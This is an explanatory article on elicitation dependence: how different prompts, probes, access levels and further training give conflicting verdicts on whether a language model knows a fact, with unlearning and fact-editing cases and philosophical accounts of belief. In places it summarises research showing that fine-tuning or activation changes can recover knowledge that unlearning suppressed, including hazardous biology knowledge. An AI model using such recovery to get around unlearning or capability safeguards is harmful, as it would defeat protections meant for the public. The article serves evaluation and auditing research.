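# Elicitation dependence in auditing what a language model knows

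## What an auditor of a model's knowledge can observe

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, after which it can answer questions about subjects such as history and chemistry without looking anything up. Companies, regulators and outside researchers often audit a model to find out what it knows, either by asking it questions or by examining the numbers inside it. Any procedure that draws information out of a model in this way is an elicitation method. Two elicitation methods can support opposite conclusions about whether the same model knows a particular fact. This dependence of the conclusion on the method is called elicitation dependence.

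An auditor observes the text or numbers a model produces under a particular condition, not the model's knowledge directly. Outputs produced under different conditions can disagree, and the steps between a question and its answer help show how.

### From prompt to text

The model receives a prompt, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "owl" come to reflect that "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position. In the slightly simplified form that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*,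 give for a layer *l*:

h(l+1) = h(l) + MLP( h(l) + Attention( h(l) ) )

Here h(l) is the hidden state at layer *l*. Hidden states, or activations, exist only while the model processes a particular input, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and even a modest model has billions of them. They determine what attention and the MLP do, and they stay the same for every prompt. People who say a fact is "in the model" usually mean it is in the weights, but the weights carry no labels, so an auditor with the complete file cannot look up an owl in it.

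After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(z(i)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens *j*, where z is the logit. The program then samples one token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) lists a model's probabilities for the next token as 0.22 for "magic", 0.17 for "at" and 0.09 for "the", with the rest spread over other tokens. An auditor who repeatedly samples the next token will see "magic" a little more than one time in five, although the model's weights are the same each time.

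*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) arranges what an auditor can observe as a chain from training data to hidden states, probabilities and finally text. The chain is useful for organising the analysis, as the paper intends, but it is not a proven causal path. An auditor can measure at any stage, and the results can differ between stages. For rare facts in the study, a classifier using the hidden states scored 84%, while the model's answers scored 54%.

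### Changing a finished model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. It adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which typically makes the tokens of the new text more probable.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows specified knowledge. Most methods fine-tune the model with two aims, to lose the material in a forget set and to keep the material in a retain set. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task as minimising ℓf(θ; Df) + λ·ℓr(θ; Dr), where θ is the weights, Df and Dr are the forget and retain sets, ℓf and ℓr measure how far the model still is from each aim, and λ sets how much retention counts. Depending on the method, ℓf is computed from the model's outputs or its activations on the forget set, and no term in the formula measures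 whether a fact has gone from the weights.

Fact editing is narrower. The editor picks a single statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and changes a small group of weights so that the model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is. Its answers about everything else should stay the same.

### One owl, five tests

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They replaced the books' distinctive terms with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), recorded what the model predicted for the altered text, and fine-tuned it to make much the same predictions on the original text. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero, and the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director.

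Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, then put this model through a much wider set of tests and compared it with the original. One item in their trivia set is the name of Harry's owl, which is Hedwig. Their results are averages over many items, so the owl serves here to show what each test looks like, and the verdicts belong to the whole set. (In the sample of grading that they print, the contestant's answer is "Steven".)

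An auditor can ask a direct question, such as the name of Harry Potter's owl, and have another language model, GPT-4, compare the reply with the answer key. On short questions like this, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. An auditor who used only this test would conclude that the unlearning had failed.

An auditor can also test for the same fact with an unfinished story, such as one in which Harry opens a cage and calls his owl by name. Eldan and Russinovich had used a similar test themselves. GPT-4 graded each continuation for details unique to the books, and the unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original. This suggests that most of the knowledge is gone, but Lynch and colleagues suspected that the test overstated how much the model had forgotten, because a high score requires names from the books and the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid those names.

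Lighter rewording may have much less effect. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared bookish and conversational versions of the same questions in 13 models from Google and OpenAI and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. But those models had not been trained to fail on a chosen set of questions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that unlearned models made far fewer errors when the questions differed from the ones used in the unlearning.

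In a multiple-choice question, the auditor offers "Hedwig" and one wrong name, and the model replies A or B. With this format, the large gap between the two models shrank to a small one. A plausible reason is that the model doesn't have to produce any words from the books.

Multiple choice can also mislead in the other direction. Many tests don't have the model generate any text. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), for instance, compares the logits of the letters A to D and takes the highest as the answer. This method always yields an answer, even from a model that can no longer write a sentence. Fan and colleagues describe two models, unlearned by different methods, that chose the same wrong letter on a biosecurity question. When asked to answer in their own words, one repeated a meaningless fragment and the other produced a broken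 sentence. In the first model, the logits of all four letters had fallen to similarly low values, so its wrong choice reflected general damage and was poor evidence that one fact was missing.

A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as the right answer, from another model's activations. Lynch and colleagues fed both models the two-choice questions, recorded the activations at the last token, and trained a separate probe for each layer. On the easier questions, the probes picked out the right answer equally well in both models. On the harder ones, the probes trained on labelled answers did somewhat worse with the unlearned model. Researchers disagree about how much of a probe's success comes from the model and how much from the probe, but an auditor who takes the result at face value will think the owl's name is still in the unlearned model.

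**A question after brief further training.** The auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model on excerpts from the books and repeats the story-completion test. After training on 8,000 sentences, roughly a tenth of the series, the model's score returned to near that of the original model. This is the hardest of the five results to interpret because the excerpts may well contain the owl's name. The training could therefore have taught the model the fact again (reteaching) rather than brought out something still in the weights (recovery).

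The choice of training text also matters a great deal. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), experimenters suppressed a secret that a model had memorised. One step of training on the secret brought it back, but fifty steps on background text that never mentioned the secret did not.

So a single model looks nearly untouched under direct questions and badly depleted under story completion. Neither measurement is a mistake.

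### Elicitation dependence, more exactly

Let θ be a model's weights, *f* a fact, *e* an elicitation method and *b* the elicitation budget, meaning the prompts, samples, computing power, data and access that the audit allows. The auditor's verdict is a function V(θ, f, e, b). Elicitation dependence means that V changes with *e* or *b* while θ and *f* stay fixed.

Sampling noise can make answers differ between two runs of the same method, so differences between methods matter only if they remain after the auditor repeats each method enough times. Further training needs separate handling because it replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′. The auditor then measures θ′, and a conclusion about θ requires an additional argument about what the training supplied.

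Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues treat a model as having mastered a fact if it answers the corresponding question correctly, which is a natural starting point. But several questions correspond to the owl's name, and the model gets some right and some wrong. Whether it "knows" the name then depends on what counts as knowing a fact.

### What depends on the verdict

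Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it has a dangerous capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If evaluators try many prompts and get nothing useful, the model may lack the capability, or they may not have found the right prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour the model can produce. They add that testers can't try every prompt, because there are far more possible twenty-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

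A developer may also need to establish whether unlearning removed private data, a copyrighted novel or hazardous knowledge. The auditor then has to support a claim that the material is absent, and the Harry Potter model shows how easily one favourable measure can lead to such a claim. Finally, an auditor may need to determine whether an edit changed a fact or only the reply to one sentence. If a model now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still gives directions to it from the Louvre, the edit has not changed the model's account of the world in a very useful way.

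### Levels of access

The access a developer grants determines which of these tests an auditor can run. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares an auditor who can only query a model to someone who can only crash-test a car, and an auditor who has the weights to someone who can also inspect every component. The table lists four levels of access, which are enough for most purposes. Each level includes the access described in the rows above it.

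| Access | What the auditor observes | What this adds for the owl's name |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sampled answers | Direct, reworded and multiple-choice questions, repeated as often as the budget allows |
| Token probabilities | Logits or probabilities of possible next tokens | The probability of "Hedwig" itself, even if the model never writes it |
| Activations | Hidden states at each layer | Probes |
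| Weights | All the numbers fixed by training | Changes to activations, further training, direct edits |

Seeing a model's output probabilities, rather than only its text, can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose that under some wording the right answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, and an auditor would need some 3,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%. An auditor with access to the probabilities can find the answer's probability with one query.

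Papers more often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as choosing inputs and analysing outputs, grey-box access as adding a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access as full access, including the ability to fine-tune. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, which makes sense because a developer can offer it as an online service without sharing the weights. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs and system prompts but no access to model internals. Readers therefore can't tell which tests were possible if an audit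 reports only "grey-box access".

An auditor's findings can depend on their level of access to the model. Che and colleagues took a model that scored 70% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and applied an unlearning method that lowered its score to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best of five methods that altered only the prompt raised the score to 28%, while the best of six that altered activations or weights raised it to 66%. Several of those six involved further training, so some of the gain may be reteaching, but an auditor restricted to prompts would have seen almost no sign that such a gain was possible.

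The elicitation budget also includes time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025, had a week or less.

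## What it could mean for a model to know a fact

An auditor with more time and deeper access can take more measurements, but still has to decide which of them show that a model knows something. The unlearned Harry Potter model answered short questions about the books slightly better than the original model did, but was far worse at continuing stories about them. To decide from these results whether the model still knows the books, an auditor needs a view of what knowing a fact means. It could mean showing a certain pattern of responses, having a certain internal state, or succeeding on a stated test. Much of the philosophical literature is about belief rather than knowledge. The difference matters little here, because auditors choose facts whose answers they already have, and most definitions treat knowledge as a true belief that meets some further condition.

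### Knowing as a pattern of responses

A disposition is a property like fragility or solubility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a fragile thing is disposed to break when struck. A glass can be fragile even if no one ever strikes it. Dispositionalists think belief works the same way. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) puts the view, to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. On this view, a belief exists even when no one is testing for it, and any one test provides only evidence of it.

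Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends this view by comparing beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and react as extraverts do, and no discovery about the wiring of such a person's brain would show that they had been an introvert all along. We ask what a friend believes, Schwitzgebel argues, because we care what she will do, feel and infer. He thinks conscious experience is part of the pattern in full-blown belief, so for machines he introduces a thinner notion, "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that P if, roughly:

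- it consistently gives P when someone asks about P directly;
- it often brings P in when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, claims ignorance of P, or denies what plainly follows from P;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to the text;
- all this stays fairly stable unless evidence against P turns up.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, gave the atomic number as 27, listed cobalt as number 27, and ended by saying the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that a model like this probably has no belief* about this. He found the models of the time very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

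The Harry Potter model meets the condition about direct questions at least as well as the original did. It does badly on the condition about relevance, because when Harry calls his owl in a story, the owl's name matters even though nobody has asked for it. Schwitzgebel accepts that such cases are in-between, and recommends ascribing belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute that the handling of in-between cases gives his account an advantage over its rivals. For an auditor, the more practical problem is that the verdict under Schwitzgebel's standard depends on the purpose for which belief* is ascribed.

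Interference also poses a problem for dispositional accounts. A glass packed in foam doesn't break when dropped, but it is still fragile, whereas a steel cup doesn't break because it isn't fragile. A model that refuses to discuss a virus might be like the glass, if it has the knowledge and something blocks the answer, or like the cup, if it lacks the knowledge. Dispositionalists can say that dispositions show themselves only when nothing interferes, but then they must explain what counts as interference, and a record of failed answers can't settle that. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find related problems with the idea that an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries. For a language model, it isn't clear what trying would be.

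### Knowing as an internal state

Representationalists hold that a model knows a fact if it has an internal state that stands for the fact and plays the right part in producing its answers. A model that refuses to answer could still have that state. But something inside a large network will correlate with almost anything, so the view needs a standard for which states count. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that a representation must meet to count as belief-like.

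*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) offers a more detailed account of tacit knowledge, based on 1990 work by the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A database that contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up has explicit knowledge. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, which is easy to achieve. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. Tacit knowledge requires a structure that helps produce the answers, though nobody can simply read it off.

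Davies set three conditions for it. Budding illustrates them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do, so language models meet this condition easily.

*Causal systematicity*, the demanding criterion, requires the model to produce "Paris" through one common mechanism for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, and "Berlin" through another for every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate's.

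*Syntactic structure* requires prompts with the same meaning to share some property inside the network, so that they all reach the same mechanism.

A second network could instead have memorised every prompt separately. It would give the same answers, so an auditor could not tell the two networks apart by asking the questions on the list, but could do so by intervening on their internals. Altering the common mechanism in the systematic network changes all its answers about the Eiffel Tower and leaves those about the Brandenburg Gate alone, while altering one link in the memorising network changes one answer. This is the best argument for looking inside a model, because an auditor limited to those prompts would miss a real difference.

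Davies himself denied that neural networks could meet the third condition. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no single property that could determine how the network processes them. Budding relaxes the condition and requires only that similar inputs produce nearby activations. Her evidence that real models are causally systematic comes from fact-editing experiments in which a change to one statement mostly carried over to paraphrases. She calls this evidence preliminary because the changes did not carry over perfectly and other researchers got similar results by editing elsewhere in the network.

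Davies's definition only partly frees knowledge from queries. A process is systematic *relative to a pattern* in a set of inputs and outputs, and somebody has to say which prompts belong to the pattern. "The Eiffel Tower is in" clearly belongs, but a request for walking directions from the Louvre is harder to place. The definition therefore depends on a class of possible queries, even though nobody has to put any of them to the model. A network might also have one mechanism for trivia questions and another for stories. It would then have tacit knowledge relative to each class of prompts but not relative to the two together. That would fit the Harry Potter results, although the published tests can't show whether it is what happened.

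### Knowing as passing a test

The remaining option is the operational view, on which "the model knows *f*" means only that the model passes test T for *f*. One advantage of this view is that anyone can rerun the test. Another is that two auditors who seem to disagree about the Harry Potter model no longer disagree once each names the test. The view also matches how researchers already work. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the field's practice to a 2019 paper that counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __".

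But few people care about test T for its own sake. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because they may want it to file their taxes, and care little about its score on a particular set of problems. Kearns also cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem changed models' scores a lot. Most people would conclude that the scores are flawed, but a strict operationalist can't, because if each wording defines its own kind of knowledge, there is no other knowledge that the score could fail to measure.

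Psychologists address this problem in personality questionnaires by treating the trait as a latent variable, a quantity nobody observes directly, and inferring it from how many imperfect measurements vary together. But according to Kearns, when researchers apply this method to language models' test scores, the "capability" they extract is often a proxy for model size.

Practice is also less consistent than the operational view requires, because researchers who edit facts often set a stricter standard for knowing after the edit than before it. Fierro and colleagues note that these researchers typically use a single wording to establish that a model knows a fact, but require correct answers to paraphrases before they call the edit a success.

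### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people what they thought knowledge was. About half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Each person rated five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

| To know *p* is to have | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
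|---|---|---|
| A true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| A true belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that belief and justification cannot explain | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| A true belief reached by aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| A belief that helps in making correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

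The predictive definition is close to how researchers actually test models, but most of the philosophers rejected it. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their wording put some people off. When asked whether language models know anything at present, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% yes. More thought such models could know things in theory: 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The sample is small, with only about 38 computer scientists, so the gap between 31% and 34% is one person. The survey still shows that people who argue over whether a model "knows" something often use the word differently.

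A single model can also meet some of the definitions and fail others. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals. It said yes, and that they have fur. But it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. If knowledge requires a true belief that is consistent with everything else the model believes, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this if a justification is enough, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals. It also meets the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

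The full consistency requirement is too strict for people as well. Under it, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them.

### Some method or every method

All these accounts need a collection of situations. Dispositionalists need the circumstances in which the responses should appear, Davies needs the prompts that share a pattern, and an operationalist needs a test. Call the collection E, a set of elicitation methods. "The model knows *f*" is then an incomplete sentence until someone says what is in E and how many of its members have to succeed. Let S(θ, f, e, b) be 1 if method *e*, within budget *b*, gets the fact *f* out of a model with weights θ, and 0 otherwise. There are two natural readings:

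Some-method: S(θ, f, e, b) = 1 for at least one *e* in E

Every-method: S(θ, f, e, b) = 1 for all *e* in E

Suppose the Harry Potter model's average results held for the owl, so that it could name Hedwig in answer to a short question but not in a story. If E includes both tests, the model knows the name on the some-method reading but not on the every-method reading. Adding methods to E can change a some-method verdict only from no to yes, and an every-method verdict only from yes to no. An auditor who reports a verdict without reporting E therefore leaves out something that could reverse it.

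The right reading depends on who relies on the answer. Someone worried about biological weapons needs the some-method reading, because an attacker needs only one method that works. A hospital that wants a model to mention a drug interaction whenever it matters needs something close to the every-method reading. Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts a model has encoded from facts it can recall. Saying that a model has encoded a fact is a some-method claim about favourable conditions, while recall is about whether the model can answer the ordinary question.

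On the some-method reading, the claim that a model doesn't know a fact means that every method in E fails to elicit it, so a single success refutes the claim. Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that unlearning removed a book, have the same form.

A compromise would be to require success on most of E, which is roughly what Schwitzgebel's "consistently" and "frequently" amount to. But the proportion depends on how many versions of each method E includes. If E holds ten wordings of the trivia question and one story, the Harry Potter model might succeed on 91% of it, but with one wording and ten stories it would succeed on only 9%. The auditor therefore has to weight the methods, and the weights will depend on what the auditor thinks matters. Other researchers grade each method by how often it ranks right answers above wrong ones, which gives degrees of knowledge but doesn't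 settle which methods to include.

### Two extremes

If E contains a single prompt, the two readings coincide, and the model counts as knowing almost nothing. With the prompt "Name Harry Potter's owl", everything in the weights that doesn't bear on owls counts as unknown. Even if E contains one prompt for each fact, the result can depend on how each prompt is worded. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. An auditor who had picked the longer sentence would have to report that the model doesn't know the capital of Germany.

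E could also include training the network on the answer key until it gets every answer right. This method works even on an untrained network with random weights, if the network is large enough. The some-method reading then implies that the untrained network knows the whole key.

An auditor can easily mistake what a probe has learned for what the model knows. A random network usually turns different questions into different activations, and a large enough probe can learn which answer goes with which activations. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case, a representation that assigns each sentence a unique whole number. The numbers are only labels, so a probe that gets answers from them must itself contain the answers.

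Repeated sampling can do the same. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so any name will come out eventually. If an untrained network spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, a particular three-token name would appear about once in 125 trillion attempts. An auditor with unlimited samples and an answer key could find it and claim that the network knew it, but the knowledge would come from the auditor's choice of which sample to keep.

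So a bound on E must exclude any method that would produce *f* from a model that lacks *f*. That rules out prompts and training texts that state the answer, probes trained on the facts they are meant to test, and searches long enough to find the answer by luck. An auditor can check a method on a control model, with weights θ₀, that never learned the fact, and admit the method only if S(θ₀, f, e, b) = 0.

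The control has to be a model that hasn't learned the fact but is otherwise about as capable as the one under audit. A random network can't process language, so it would fail even on a prompt that contained the answer. That prompt would then look admissible, even though it would work on any competent model that had learned nothing about Harry Potter.

A control that had never seen the sentence "cobalt is two places to the right of manganese" could still work it out from the atomic numbers, so the rule would exclude ordinary questions about it. That seems right if the aim is to find out what a model learned from a particular text, but it is the wrong result for an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, because a model that can work out a hazardous step is as worrying as one that remembers it.

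Help can also be partial. Suppose an owl has one of 1,024 equally likely names. Identifying the name takes 10 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A test that offers "Hedwig" and one wrong name supplies 9 of those bits. The model can still show that it has the last bit, but an auditor shouldn't credit it with all 10. It would be better to measure how much information each method supplies and subtract that from the total.

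### Information that an observer can use

Claude Shannon's theory of information, from the 1940s, is an awkward tool for this because it measures how far one thing reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with an intercepted message in cipher. The message carries a great deal of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to everyone else.

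Their alternative, V-information or usable information, limits the observer to a set 𝒱 of prediction functions (𝒱 has nothing to do with the verdict V of the previous section). A function *g* in the set takes an observation *x* and returns probabilities for the possible values of an unknown *y*. It may also make a prediction without any observation, written ∅. The definitions are:

H𝒱(Y|X) = the minimum over *g* in 𝒱 of the average of −log g[x](y)

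H𝒱(Y|∅) = the minimum over *g* in 𝒱 of the average of −log g[∅](y)

I𝒱(X→Y) = H𝒱(Y|∅) − H𝒱(Y|X)

The quantity −log g[x](y) is large when the function gives the true value a low probability, so H𝒱 is the observer's average surprise with the best available function. (Strictly, it is the lowest value the functions can approach.) Usable information is how much seeing X reduces this average surprise.

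Suppose half of the intercepted messages are about an attack and half are about supplies. Without seeing a message, an observer can do no better than predict 50% for each, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer who can only count words learns nothing from the encrypted messages, so the usable information is 0. Once somebody has decrypted them, the same observer can look for the word "attack", and the usable information rises to nearly 1 bit. An observer who can break the cipher could already get that information from the encrypted messages.

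Computation has thus created usable information. This can't happen in Shannon's theory, where the data processing inequality guarantees that no operation on X can increase its information about Y. Xu and colleagues recover Shannon's measure as the special case in which 𝒱 contains every possible function. Defining the removal of a fact by Shannon's mutual information therefore assumes an observer with no computational limits.

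The difference matters a great deal for language models. A model can make the answer to a question easier to extract, but Shannon's measure doesn't capture this contribution. For fixed weights, the model's hidden state is computed only from the question, so by that measure it can't contain more information about the right answer than the question did. Yet a simple reader that knows nothing of the books cannot find the name from the words "Harry Potter's owl is called" alone, and may find it easily from the hidden state after the model has processed them. Training put the ability to do this processing into the weights.

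The set 𝒱 does much the same job as E, and it needs a bound for the same reasons. With all functions allowed, as Hewitt and colleagues observe, no representation is more useful than another as long as each can be converted into the other without loss. They also provide a way to do the subtraction. They train one probe on a baseline B alone and another on B together with the representation R, and take the difference:

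I𝒱(R→Y | B) = H𝒱(Y|B) − H𝒱(Y|B, R)

When the question is the baseline, the result measures what the model's processing adds for an observer of that power. The correction can change conclusions. In ELMo, an older language model, usable information about words' parts of speech appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next under a plain comparison with the input layer. The corrected figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information the input layer had already supplied.

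Usable information is an average over many cases. It can measure how much a model contributes to answering a large set of trivia questions, but not whether the model knows one particular answer. If the only question is the name of Harry's owl, a function that always returns "Hedwig" answers it without the model. That leaves no uncertainty for the model to reduce, so the usable information is zero whatever the model has learned.

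### One belief inferred from sixteen prompts

If a model has something like a belief behind its answers, an observer should be able to infer it from some answers and use it to predict others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and experiments with two possible results. They used 16 prompts for each case. Some asked for a probability, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

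Several of the decision prompts were equivalent but framed differently. A model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least one in three, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. Someone maximising the expected score would make the same decision in all three cases.

Smolin and Wilder then represented each case by a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j* they assumed

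logit Pr(yes) = α(j) + β(j) · logit(z), with β(j) > 0

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). A higher belief must always make "yes" more likely, while α(j) and β(j) let each prompt have its own threshold and its own noise. The restriction is essential. With no limit on how *z* maps to answers, one number could encode any behaviour at all. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, makes the same point in more general terms: an observer can rationalise anything by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires, so the attribution is useful only against some standard of how a rational agent would behave. It is the random network's answer key again, this time hidden in the interpretation.

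A single hidden number per case worked well for the most capable models. Beliefs inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions, and beliefs inferred from the decisions predicted the probability answers, with a ranking accuracy of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions for these models stayed accurate when the experimenters held out an entire type of framing, an entire domain, or both. A second hidden number per case brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models did much worse, and their thresholds shifted with the framing. They often accepted a bet only at a higher probability.

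This is good evidence for attributing a belief independently of any *single* query. The number isn't the answer to any of the 16 prompts, and it predicts answers that weren't used to infer it. The strict operational view can't explain that. It is weaker evidence for attributing a belief independently of all queries, since the number gets its meaning from its relation to a family of prompts about the same yes-or-no unknown. It also doesn't settle the argument between dispositionalists and representationalists. All 16 prompts contained the same patient profile, so a model that estimated the risk afresh each time would pass even if it had no lasting state representing the patient's illness. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

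It is also unclear what holds the belief. In a further experiment with two of the models, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about a case five times, then sampled five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The weights were the same throughout, so part of what the observer measures belongs to the weights together with a particular piece of reasoning. Evidence from one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers after another, though usually less well.

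These were uncertain cases described in the prompt, whereas an auditor usually asks about facts stored in training. None of the models had gone through unlearning, but the same method could be applied to one that had. An experimenter would take several hundred facts from the Harry Potter books, ask for each in several ways, and fit one number per fact and a threshold for each type of prompt. Because of the separate thresholds, the fit could still hold if stories were harder than trivia questions for every fact. It would fail if the facts the model still gave in trivia answers were no more likely than the others to appear in its stories. In that case, "the model knows the owl's name" would not describe any single thing. The published averages for the Harry Potter model are compatible with either result.

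## How wording, sampling and reasoning change the answer

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues tested language models with a single fill-in-the-blank sentence for each fact. A year later, Jiang and colleagues got higher scores on the same kind of fact by using better prompts. The first scores were therefore lower bounds, and nobody could tell how much higher scores would be with still better prompts.

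Berglund and colleagues later described a more persistent failure, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played their first gig, but can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. An auditor who asked only the second question would conclude that the model had never learned the fact.

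### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but doesn't produce. A language model extracted facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, wrote questions about them, and used Google Search to reject questions with more than one possible answer. The researchers then checked doubtful cases by hand and kept 2,150 facts. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions about each fact follow the same plan:

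- Two begin with the article's own text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the bassist.
- Two ask for the bassist without the article's text, once in wording close to the article's and once conversationally.
- Two reverse questions, worded in the same two ways, ask which band Paterson formed.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

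Thirteen models answered every question eight times without reasoning and eight times with it. (Reasoning here means that the model writes intermediate text before its answer, either because its developer trained it to or because the prompt tells it to.) One of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded all the answers and set aside the few that it couldn't call right or wrong. With *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers, the grade of a question *q* is g(q) = c / (c + i), and a model passes if the grade is above 0.5. The main definitions are:

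Encoded: the model passes at least one of the two questions that include the article's text, without reasoning

Known: the model passes all four of the direct and reverse questions, without options to choose from

So "encoded" is a some-method claim and "known" an every-method claim, each about its own set of questions.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
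|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 77% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14% | 1% | 2% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues report that these models couldn't recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning, though their detailed results are closer to 26–34%. They conclude that the best models' errors are mostly failures of recall.

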